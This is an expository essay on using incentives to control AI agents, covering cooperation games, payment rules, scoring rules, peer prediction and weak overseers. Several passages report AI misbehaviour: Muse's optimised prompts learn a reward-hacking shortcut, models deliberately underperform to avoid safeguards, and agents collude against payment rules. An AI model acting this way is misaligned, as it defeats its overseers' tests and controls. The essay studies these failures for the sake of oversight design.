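An analyst who takes the payoffs from the prompt will still predict Fable's behavior incorrectly. The obvious fix is to assume that Fable also values its partner's payoff. If it valued both payoffs equally, querying would be worth $0.80 - k$ to it, which is positive at every cost tested, so it should always query. Perrault and Wilder similarly found that a later version, Fable 5.1, valued credits for most other models as highly as its own in a simulation where models earn fictional credits. Telling it that future partners would see its decisions made little difference, which suggests that it wasn't just building a reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous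 when its decisions were public, so some of its cooperation was probably strategic.

The repair doesn't work for Opus. Opus queried in 14.8 percent of decisions when querying lowered its payoff by 0.05, but in 59 percent when the loss was larger. A fixed weight on its partner's payoff, small enough that Opus usually kept the 0.05, would produce the opposite pattern. Lowering Opus's share at the same query cost transfers reward from Opus to its partner, so Opus should query even less. Its low average error doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on decisions near the switching point.

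Fable's generosity in the scripted test also didn't carry over to the full game. With equal shares and a query cost of 0.10, it queried only 26.7 percent of the time, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost. It may have predicted that its partner was unlikely to query. Formatting errors may also have contributed, since about half of its agents broke the required message format at some stage. An operator who relied on the scripted test would have greatly overestimated Fable's performance in the full game.

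So the behavior can be good even if it was predicted wrongly, but the wrong prediction still matters. In the scripted test, raising the query cost from 0 to 0.40 lowered Fable's query rate by 1.8 points, which could be chance. If queries used up tokens that the operator needed elsewhere, a higher query cost would not have stopped Fable from making them. The operator would have to change the instructions or limit the number of queries.

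### Succeeding without doing the work

The predicted switching point assumes that an agent can learn which option is unsafe only from a warning. Malenfant deliberately left a second way to learn this in the standard version of the game, where the unsafe option always has the highest visible value. The prompt doesn't mention this pattern, but a model can discover it over many rounds.

Several models did so when Malenfant improved their prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past rounds and scores, then rewrites its own instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In three separate runs, Muse arrived at the same rule of avoiding the highest-value option and taking the next one.

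This was the right thing to learn, judging by the score. Two agents that query and use each other's warnings get 0.55 each. Two agents that use the rule get 1 each, because they also keep the 0.35 for answering the question and lose no points for querying. Muse was responding to its incentives, but they no longer favored the work the designer intended.

Malenfant then kept the new prompts but changed how safety was related to value. When the unsafe option was unrelated to value, Muse's team success fell to 12.5 percent. When the unsafe option always had the lowest value, it fell to zero, because Muse kept avoiding the highest-value option even though it was now safe. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89.1 percent of the time in the first condition and 100 percent in the second.

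Opus's results show why team success is a poor measure of cooperation. All three of its optimized prompts succeeded every time in the standard game. With one prompt, the agents always queried, and they kept succeeding after the pattern changed. With the other two, they almost never queried, and they failed after the change, as Muse did.

The four checkers could learn a similar trick. If faults nearly always appeared in recently edited files, an agent could report those files without reading them and score well until a fault appeared somewhere else. An operator can check for this by planting faults in files that haven't been edited recently.

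### Rewarding a query for what it changes

Malenfant's remedy, a method called CREDIT, rewards an agent according to how much its query improves the result. Rewarding the queries themselves would be simpler, but agents would then query whether or not anyone used the information.

CREDIT first creates several versions of every case that look identical but have different unsafe options. With two agents there are four versions, since either of the two most valuable options in each case may be the unsafe one. No rule based on visible values can be right in all four. CREDIT then replays each version $h$ with and without agent $i$'s query and compares the team's average score $R$:

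$$V_i(h) = R(\text{query}, h) - \max_a R(\text{local answer } a, h).$$

The agent's credit is the smallest of these differences, or zero if the smallest is negative. It gets no credit unless it queries in every version. This resembles the difference reward, except that it compares querying with the agent's best alternative and counts only the worst case.

Suppose both agents query, for a penalty of 0.10, and score 0.55. If one of them answers its question instead, its partner gets no warning. The average score is then 0.20 in a version where the partner chooses wrongly and 0.775 in a version where it guesses right. The query is worth 0.35 in the first version and −0.225 in the second. It earns no credit, because a single lucky guess is enough to cancel the reward for a query that was very useful in other versions.

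CREDIT uses GEPA to suggest new prompts but trains them in stages. The model learns when to query, then how to write a warning, then how to use one, and finally has to do all three together. With each of their three CREDIT prompts, Muse and Opus queried, passed on the information and succeeded every time, under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less, mostly because they didn't use the warnings they received. OLMo-7B, for example, queried 99 percent of the time in the standard game, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2 percent of rounds.

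The credit cannot explain the result for Opus. In the final stage, all three of its prompts earned zero credit on the validation cases, for the reason in the example above. They passed because the stopping rule also accepts prompts that lead agents to reliably query, warn and use warnings. The matched versions and the separate stages probably contributed more to the result.

CREDIT also doesn't ensure that a query is worthwhile. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, both agents could have succeeded by taking the option that looked best. Opus still queried every time, and no query improved the score. Each agent scored 0.55 when it could have scored 1. This may be acceptable where missing a danger would be very harmful, but an operator who wants to save tokens would want agents to query less in such cases.

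### Do models have preferences at all?

These experiments give the models payoffs and observe what they do. Incentive theory usually also assumes that agents have preferences of their own, and it is disputed whether language models do.

On the functional view, saying that an AI has preferences means only that its choices are coherent and stable, so an analyst can describe them as if the AI were maximizing some payoff. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that an auctioneer can likewise raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. A more literal reading equates preferences with training rewards, though these may not show what the finished model is optimizing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on many philosophical accounts, though some accounts may require an internal makeup closer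 to a human's. A designer of incentives doesn't need to settle whether agents have beliefs and desires if their choices are coherent.

There is evidence that models' preferences are consistent, and more so in more capable models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. On a set of ordinary questions, more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The same trend appeared for professional tasks, but it was no longer clear after the researchers excluded models that strongly favored either the first or the second option listed.

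The models also tended to avoid tedium. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they picked the shorter one more often for work like sorting words than for work like writing metaphors, even when the outputs were equally long. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. If checking code is tedious in the same way, an operator who counts only tokens will underestimate how strongly the agent tends to avoid checking.

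But a preference between two outcomes may not work as an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes for seven models from their choices, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better work 76.8 percent of the time.

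The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But they didn't ignore the prize altogether, since their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. The seven models did not include the strongest ones available, and Malenfant's results show that payoffs stated as scores in a game do affect some models. Zhou and Ackerman still rule out the shortcut of finding out what a model prefers and offering it as a bonus without further testing.

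The other objection is that choices shift with context. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a group dilemma in two logically equivalent versions. They chose the same option 4.3 percent of the time in one version and 68.8 percent in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a choice isn't a preference if reordering or relabeling the options flips it. In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for another instance when the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork" and kept the rest of the description the same.

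Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured such shifts using over 1.2 million choices by five models. They posed the same questions alone and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. The most capable of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context when comparing countries. This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, since a model can become more consistent within each context while differing more between contexts.

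Defenders of the functional view can accept all this. Bergemann and colleagues say that an AI's preferences usually depend on its instructions, so an analyst can describe a separate set of preferences for each context. But preferences measured in one context may then be a poor guide to those in another. Training also complicates measurement, because behavior can persist after the reward that produced it is gone.

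An operator needs to know whether changing a payoff has a predictable effect in the system it actually runs. It can test this by varying the reward in that system, with the real prompts and tasks, and then set the reward somewhat above the measured switching point. Suppose a checker starts checking at a reward of 2 points in a laboratory test, and moving to real work can change that figure by a factor of up to 2.47 in either direction. The switching point in real work could then be as low as 0.8 points or as high as 4.9, so a reward of 3 points might produce no checks at all.

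## Getting agents to report truthfully

If an operator asks an agent what reward it needs, the agent gains by overstating the amount. The same problem arises whenever the operator needs information that only the agent has, such as how likely a part of the program is to contain a fault, or what the agent is able to do. The operator has to set rewards so that the agent does best by reporting truthfully.

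### An auction for one task

Three agents could do a task, at costs of 3, 5 and 9 points, and each knows only its own cost. If the operator gives the task to the agent that reports the lowest cost and pays it that amount, the first agent gains nothing by reporting 3. It will report the highest cost it thinks will still win the task. If it guesses too high, the task goes to an agent with a higher cost.

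In a second-price auction, the agent with the lowest report still gets the task, but the operator pays it the second-lowest report. If all three agents are honest, the first does the task for 5 points and gains 2. It would get the same 5 points with any other report below 5 and would lose the task with any report above 5. The second agent could win only by reporting less than 3, which would get it 3 points for work that costs it 5. The third would lose 6 points by doing the same. Honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, because its report affects whether it wins but not what it gets for winning. Agents that learn by trial and error may still not settle on honest reports.

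The guarantee covers only agents acting alone. If the second agent agrees to report 9, the operator has to pay the first agent 9 instead of 5. The first agent's gain rises from 2 to 6, and it can share the extra 4 points with the second, which gives up nothing because it wasn't going to win. The operator can limit this loss by announcing a maximum payment. With a maximum of 6, the two agents can raise the payment by only 1 point, but the operator gets no work done if every agent's cost is above 6.

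### Payments for larger decisions

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, which take their name from three economists, extend this auction to decisions that involve many tasks and agents. The operator chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and pays agent $i$

$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*) - \max_{x} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x),$$

where $v_j(x)$ is the value agent $j$ reports for outcome $x$ (negative if it has to work), and the maximum covers the outcomes possible without agent $i$. In the auction, the other agents bear no cost when the first agent does the task, and would bear 5 without it, so the payment is $0 - (-5) = 5$. An honest agent's payoff is then the total value minus a term it cannot influence. This is the logic of the difference reward, except that the operator learns the values from the agents' reports.

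VCG payments can be even more vulnerable to coordination than the simple auction. Suppose one agent can check a whole program at a cost of 5 points, and two others can each check half, at costs of 3 and 4. If all three report honestly, the first agent does the work and gets 7, which is what the other two would have cost. But the other two can win the work by both reporting a cost of zero. The operator then pays each of them 5, because if either were missing, it would have to hire the first agent for 5. Together they get 10 points for work that costs them 7. Neither could have gained by reporting zero alone.

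VCG payments can also require outside money. If Erika sold Peter the piano under VCG, she would receive the amount he values it at, and he would pay the amount she values it at. If she values it at 0.5 and he values it at 0.8, she gets 0.8 and he pays 0.5, so somebody else has to add 0.3, which is the entire gain from the sale. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6.

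No cleverer rule avoids this problem. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) cites a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When two traders have private values and it isn't certain that a sale is worthwhile, no mechanism can make every worthwhile sale happen, balance its budget and leave both traders willing to take part. This holds even if honesty only has to be best when the other trader is honest too. For example, a fixed fee of 1/12 from each trader would cover the average shortfall without changing what either gains by lying, but some traders would then refuse to take part. If the piano is worth 0.9 to Erika, she expects to gain only 0.005 before the fee, so she would stay out.

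According to Ghoroghi, the designer has to decide which property to relax and what loss to accept as a result. An operator that runs all the agents can make them take part or cover the shortfall itself. The limit matters more when agents work for different firms, since any firm can withdraw its agent.

### Reports the operator can check later

Sometimes the operator wants an agent's opinion on something it will later learn for itself, such as whether a part of the program has a fault. A scoring rule rewards the report according to what happens, and it is proper if an agent expects its highest score from stating its true belief. With the quadratic rule, an agent that reports a probability $p$ of a fault gets

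$$1 - (1-p)^2 \ \text{ if there is a fault, and } \ 1 - p^2 \ \text{ if there is none.}$$

An agent that believes the probability is 30 percent expects a score of $0.3 \times 0.51 + 0.7 \times 0.91 = 0.79$ from reporting 30 percent. It expects 0.75 from reporting 50 percent and 0.70 from reporting zero. A simpler rule, which sets the score equal to the probability the agent assigned to the actual result, is not proper, because the agent would expect 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from reporting zero.

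A proper rule can still fail if the agent cares what the operator does with the report, or if the report influences the verdict that determines its score. In *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), the principle is that a report may inform the decision but "must not write its own answer key." Honesty is sure to remain best if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is what honesty gains under an independent verdict, $D$ is the agent's interest in the decision, $L$ is how much the score can depend on the verdict, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's own report can shift the verdict's probabilities.

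In the example, an agent that reports zero instead of 30 percent loses 0.09, and $L$ is 1. Suppose the agent gains 0.1 if the operator skips a repair, and its report can shift the verdict by 0.02. The condition fails because 0.09 is less than $0.1 + 0.04$. Multiplying the score by 5 fixes this, since 0.45 is more than $0.1 + 0.2$. But if the report can shift the verdict by 0.05, no multiplier is enough, because $2L\varepsilon$ is 0.10, which is more than 0.09, and it grows as fast as $\gamma$. The operator would have to make the verdict more independent of the report. For example, it could settle a random half of the cases using hidden tests that the agent can't influence, which would halve $\varepsilon$.

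Della Penna also warns against scoring every adviser against the group's shared conclusion. If many advisers have overlapping information, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as their number grows. Scoring each adviser against a conclusion that leaves out its own report avoids this.

### Reports nobody can check

If the operator will never learn the answer, it can compare agents' reports with each other. This is peer prediction. Suppose two agents read the same part of a program, half of all parts have a fault, and each agent independently judges correctly 80 percent of the time. Honest agents then agree in 68 percent of cases. One possible score is

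$$\log \Pr(\text{other's report} \mid \text{own report}) - \log \Pr(\text{other's report}),$$

which is $\log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31$ when they agree and $\log(0.32/0.5) = -0.45$ when they don't. If the other agent is honest, an honest agent averages 0.066. An agent that always reports "no fault" without reading averages −0.069.

There are also equilibria in which the reports carry no information. If both agents always report "no fault" and the probabilities in the score reflect this, each report is certain in advance, so both agents score zero and neither can raise its score by reading the code. The problem is worse if the operator keeps using probabilities from honest agents, because two agents that always agree then score 0.31 each time, more than four times what honest agents score.

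*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this score to language models that answer questions in free text. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. Their proof assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how the answers are related.

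It also leaves out effort. In the example, if reading the code takes effort worth 2 points and the operator multiplies the score by 20, an agent does better by reading when the other reads. But when both read, each ends up with $1.33 - 2 = -0.67$, while two agents that never read get zero. The honest equilibrium still exists, but both agents would prefer the one in which neither reads.

A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts. For a question with four possible answers and moderate differences in belief, limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The experiments used far fewer, so their results have to be judged without support from the theorem.

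In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer deceptively. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well. A weak expert can be an advantage because it cannot answer the question itself, so another model's answer changes its predictions more.

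The method's average peer scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the models were deceptive. This mostly didn't happen with a smaller expert. The retraining used a fixed set of scored answers, so it doesn't show whether models that kept learning would move toward an uninformative equilibrium.

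### Agents that hide what they can do

So far, agents have reported costs or facts. Bergemann and colleagues extend the theory to agents whose abilities and aims are both unknown. An agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the world, and the information it will receive while working. With several agents, it also includes beliefs about the others' types, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. A "report" can be anything the operator observes before setting the rules, such as a test score or a track record.

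Abilities differ from other private information because an agent can hide them but not fake them. For example, an agent that can repair a security flaw can fail the repair test on purpose, but an agent that can't repair it cannot pass.

The agent acts after it reports, so the rules have to make both honesty and obedience worthwhile. Checking them separately isn't enough. Suppose an operator watches able agents closely and leaves weak ones alone, and an able agent has these payoffs:

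| | Follows instructions | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows its ability** | 3 | 1 |
| **Hides its ability** | 2 | 5 |

The agent gains 2 points by hiding its ability and then disobeying, though it would lose by doing either alone. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer who rules out such combined deviations loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which agents report their types honestly and follow recommendations. If the numbers of types, signals and actions are finite and the rewards don't depend on the state of the world, a computer can check in polynomial time whether any rewards support a given plan, but finding the best plan is harder.

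Their model of deliberate underperformance shows when tests are useful. An agent decides how large a change to make to a program, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can see the right size, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, but prefers a change larger than that by its bias $b$. The operator can't see the right size and can only cap the size of the change. Its loss is the square of the difference between the actual size and the right one. If the operator knows the bias, and the bias is at most 1/2, the best cap is $1 - b$, or the agent's own limit if that is lower.

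When abler agents are less biased, testing their ability lets the operator do as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias from the start. Suppose a weak agent can make changes up to 0.6 and has a bias of 0.4, while an abler one can make any change and has a bias of 0.1. The best caps are 0.6 for the weak agent and 0.9 for the abler one. The abler agent gets the higher cap by showing its ability, and the weak agent can't imitate it.

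When more capable agents are also more biased, the test is useless. Suppose the weak agent can make changes up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while the more capable agent has a bias of 0.4. The operator would like to cap the weak agent at 0.8 and the more capable one at 0.6, but the more capable agent would then deliberately fail the test to get the looser cap. The operator can do no better than to give both agents the same cap, which is about 0.71 if the operator is equally likely to face either one.

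This is a problem for AI companies that require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Bergemann and colleagues note that models have underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to removal of the ability being tested. In their model, a restriction that tightens with measured ability fails if the agent understands it, because the agent can avoid it by underperforming. An outside check on ability could help only if the agent cannot fool that too.

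### Using agents to check each other's reports

With several agents, each one's report can help test the others'. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, put here in terms of software, a change to a program is safe half the time, and both agents then see a good sign. Otherwise, one of them, chosen at random, sees a bad sign. The operator wants both to vote for release only if the change is safe, but each agent gains 1 point by voting for release. An agent with a good sign believes the other also has one with probability 2/3. An agent with a bad sign is certain the other's is good. A quadratic score based on these beliefs gives an agent the following:

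| | Other reports good | Other reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports good** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports bad** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a good sign expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. With a bad sign, it expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. The operator also subtracts the point each agent would gain by voting for release and forbids any vote except the one it recommends. Honesty and obedience are then an equilibrium, and the operator always gets the right decision.

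More generally, if every type has different beliefs about the other agents, rewards of this kind can support any plan the agents are able to carry out, provided the score is large enough. If an agent could gain up to $M$ by lying, and the squared distance between two types' beliefs is at least $\delta$, multiplying the score by $M/\delta$ is enough. In the example, $\delta$ is 2/9, so a multiplier of 45 is enough for a possible gain of 10 points. If the types' beliefs were nearly the same, with $\delta = 0.001$, the multiplier would be 10,000.

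The designer also has to know what each type of agent believes. If an agent with a good sign is actually 90 percent sure that the other has one too, it expects to score 0.71 by telling the truth and 0.80 by lying, so the same score gives it a reason to lie. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having the expert estimate the probabilities, but the result then depends on the expert's estimates.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports a good sign and the other always reports a bad one, neither gains by changing its report, and the operator never releases a safe change. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the intended behavior be an equilibrium. They leave to future work rules that exclude bad equilibria and so might deter collusion.

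They also show how an operator could use competition to correct biases it doesn't know. Two agents each choose an action that should match the same right answer, but their biases push them in opposite directions. If the operator knows how one bias is related to the other, it can work out both biases from the difference between the actions. It can then make each agent's reward depend on that difference to cancel the agent's bias. For biases of 0.3 and −0.3, one version of the rule reduces the errors to 0.03 and −0.03. A stronger version can make the errors as small as the operator likes.

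The rule's main weakness is that the operator must know how the two agents' biases are related. Suppose the operator designs it for equal and opposite biases, but they are really 0.3 and 0.1. The rule removes nearly all the difference between them but leaves errors of 0.21 and 0.19, because it can't detect the bias the agents share. This is a serious limitation if the agents are copies of one model.

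### A weak overseer for a strong agent

An operator who can't judge a strong agent's work at all may ask a weaker model to oversee it. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, the overseer knows the strong agent's bias, perhaps from reading its reasoning, but doesn't know the right action and has a bias of its own. The operator decides how much power to give the overseer, which could approve or reject the agent's involvement, choose which actions to permit, or set the agent's rewards.

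With full control of the rewards, the overseer can cancel the agent's bias and replace it with its own. Suppose the overseer's bias is 0.1 and the strong agent's is either 0 or 0.3. The operator's average loss, in thousandths, is then:

| Chance that the strong agent is biased | Approve or reject | Choose permitted actions | Choose rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
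| 50% | 45.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |

More power always helps the overseer, but it helps the operator only when the strong agent's bias is the greater worry.

The operator can do better by limiting which rewards the overseer may choose. Each permitted set of rewards exactly cancels one possible bias and makes an extreme action attractive to the agent if the overseer has misstated the bias. The overseer dislikes extreme actions even more than the operator's preferred one, so it states the bias correctly and the agent does exactly what the operator wants. The operator only needs to know an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

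This design assumes that the overseer makes no mistakes. If the overseer honestly underestimates the strong agent's bias by 0.1, the agent takes the extreme action in a tenth of cases. When the overseer's own bias is limited to 0.1, the extreme action has to be above about 1.56, while the right action is never above 1. An ordinary measurement error would therefore trigger a threat that is harmless in theory.

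### Free rewards and binding promises

These results assume that rewards are free and unlimited. An operator that rewards agents with tokens or money can't multiply a score by 10,000, and even training rewards often have an upper limit.

The designer also has to keep its promises. In the underperformance example, the operator sets a cap of 0.71 for both agents. If an agent then revealed that it was the more capable and more biased of the two, the operator would want to lower its cap to 0.6. An agent that expected this would hide its ability, even though the original rule gave it no reason to. Developers that retrain their models after every round of tests may find it hard to credibly promise not to use what they learn.

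Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the designer's beliefs are fixed and nobody in the model can revise the rules when conditions change. Its preferred example is an electricity market in which devices bid every few minutes, so the price rises when too many draw power at once. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because an operator that can easily correct a bad rule can also break a good one. A possible compromise is to commit in advance to how and when the rules may change.

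Bergemann and colleagues call their work preliminary and their examples deliberately stylized. They acknowledge that the theory is static, while real agents act over long periods and designers adjust to what they see. They also say that current agents may lack the elaborate beliefs about other agents that the model allows, and that a designer would want rules that don't depend on such details.

### An auction for the next word

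An auction for text generated by language models needs much less knowledge of what agents want. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, consider advertisers that share one piece of text. Each supplies a language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token, and a single bid. The auction mixes the probabilities in proportion to the bids:

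$$q = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

It then draws a token from the mixture $q$, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An ordinary auction would require knowing how much each agent values every possible mixture, but a language model gives only the probabilities it prefers. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume only that an agent prefers one mixture to another if each probability in the first is at least as close to the agent's preferred value as in the second, and errs in the same direction. For example, an agent that prefers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens would choose 0.7 and 0.3 over 0.8 and 0.2. The assumption doesn't rank 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.8 and 0.2, because the errors go in opposite directions.

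This is enough for a second-price rule. Suppose one agent wants the next word to be "Alpha", and the other wants "Beta" and bids 1. If the first agent bids $b$, "Alpha" has probability $b/(b+1)$. The auction draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and chooses "Alpha" if the first agent's bid is at least $r/(1-r)$, which is then the price that agent pays. Suppose the first agent bids 1. For $r = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.67, so the auction chooses "Alpha" and the agent pays 0.67. For $r = 0.6$, the threshold is 1.5, so the auction chooses "Beta" and the agent pays nothing. If having "Alpha" instead of "Beta" is worth 1 to the agent, bidding 1 is its best choice for every value of $r$.

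The rule works for any agent whose preferences fit the assumption, and the designer doesn't need to know how strong those preferences are. But it works only if raising a bid always moves the mixture closer to what the agent wants, which isn't true of some natural ways of mixing, such as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. With that method, if two agents both want a token to have a probability of exactly 0.5 but disagree about the other tokens, equal bids can raise its probability to 0.56. Either agent could then bring it closer to 0.5 by bidding less.

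In a demonstration with a version of Google's Bard, the auction wrote advertisements for an invented airline and an invented resort. With the simple mixture, the text named only the airline when the airline made all the bids, both businesses when the airline's share of the bids was between 75 and 40 percent, and only the resort when that share was 25 percent. When two hotels competed, roughly equal bids produced names that belonged to neither, such as "Gamma Resort" for the Gamma Hotel. The experimenters set the bids, so the demonstration shows that the mixing works but not how agents would bid. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that bidding on every token also requires a lot of communication, and considers bids on the finished text instead.

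The auction also assumes that each agent's language model reflects what the agent really wants, but an agent can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one agent wants a token to have a probability of 0.6, the other wants 0.2, and both bid 1. If the first agent is honest, the token's probability is 0.4 and the agent expects to pay 0.08. If it instead supplies a model that always chooses the token, the probability is exactly the 0.6 it wants and it expects to pay 0.15. An honest agent with the same expected payment would get a probability of only 0.46. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an agent could usefully misstate its probabilities token by token, but an advertiser could exaggerate like this without planning the whole text, by telling its model to mention the brand more often than it really wants.

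## Predicting what learning agents settle on

Suppose the operator again promises each of the four checkers 3 points if all four check. All four checking is an equilibrium, and so is none checking. If the agents learn by trial and error and start by checking half the time, the other three all check in one round out of eight. An agent therefore gains 0.375 points on average from checking and gives up 2. The agents learn to check less, the bonus becomes rarer, and soon nobody checks. They would learn to check more only if each started by checking more than about 87 percent of the time.

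This game has a good equilibrium, but learning leads the agents away from it. To predict where they end up, an analyst also has to know how they learn and where they start.

### Finding an equilibrium can take too long

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. His proof doesn't give a fast way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Their first proof covered games with four or more players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) finally extended the result to two-player games.

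The standard problem in this class resembles a search through a huge building. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and a program can compute which rooms come before and after any room. The search starts in a room with an exit but no entrance, so the path must end in another room. With $2^{100}$ rooms, walking to the end could take longer than the age of the universe, and no known shortcut always works.

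Running a group of learning agents is a computation. If the agents quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, running them would quickly solve every problem in PPAD. So unless those problems can be solved quickly, there are some games in which no practical learning method brings agents to an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

The result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular game is hard. An analyst can solve the checkers' game by going through its 16 combinations, and a computer can quickly solve any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The designer can also choose rewards that make learning easier. With difference rewards, agents that improve their choices one at a time keep raising team value until they reach an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one. An operator might prefer the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but finding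 it is harder in general than finding just any equilibrium.

Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to compute. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, review what fast methods can guarantee when payoffs run from 0 to 1. With two players, these methods can find strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. This bound rises to about 0.5 with three players and, using a standard extension, about 0.67 with four. A bound of 1 would guarantee nothing, and Deng and colleagues prove that for any fixed bound below 1, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time method can achieve it.

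That proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that the search through the building takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption about logic puzzles, the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm works for those puzzles but not for hard problems in general. Deng and colleagues add that the refutation doesn't contradict PPAD-ETH, which already allowed for savings of that size.

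OpenAI has also proved a conjecture which implies that, in large teams, finding strategies that leave all but a small fraction of agents nearly satisfied can be as hard as any problem in PPAD. This holds even if each agent has two choices and deals with only three others.

Agents might still reach an equilibrium slowly. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) ask whether any learning rule with easily computed steps eventually reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Researchers have not found one in seven decades. Some rules always converge, such as "move straight toward this equilibrium", but writing that rule requires already knowing the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that an easily computed rule that always converges would make every problem in PPAD easy to solve. They prove this for the "move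 straight" rule, but the general conjecture is open.

### Measuring regret

Many learning programs have a more modest aim, which is to keep regret low. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by always playing its best single action than it did earn:

$$R_i^T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\right].$$

Here $a_i^t$ is what agent $i$ did in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^t$ is what the others did.

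Suppose a checker earns 1 point for each round in which it checks. If it skips, it earns 3 points when the reviewer doesn't read the code and loses 3 when the reviewer does. Over ten rounds, the reviewer reads the code three times. Always checking would have earned 10 points, and always skipping would have earned $7 \times 3 - 3 \times 3 = 12$. The checker checked five times and skipped five times, and the reviewer caught it twice. It earned $5 + 9 - 6 = 8$ points, so its regret is $12 - 8 = 4$, or 0.4 per round.

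An agent that knew when the reviewer would read could have earned 24 points, but regret compares the agent only with a fixed action. The comparison also assumes that the reviewer would have read in the same three rounds whatever the agent did. A real reviewer might have read more often if the agent had always skipped.

Multiplicative weights is a common method for keeping regret low. The program gives each action a weight, and after every round it multiplies that weight by a factor that is larger the better the action would have done. It chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most 0.19 per round after ten rounds and 0.019 after a thousand, whatever the other agents do.

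### Where low regret leads

To see what happens when every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, let $p$ be the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. An agent's average regret is the difference between what its best fixed action would have earned against $p$ and what the agent did earn. If no agent has any regret left, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every fixed action } a_i'.$$

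A distribution $p$ with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but in other cases the agents' actions are correlated because the agents have been responding to the same history. The agents may also keep changing their actions indefinitely. The equilibrium conditions are linear in $p$, so a computer can find such a distribution quickly from a table of payoffs, and agents can approach one without solving the hard problem above.

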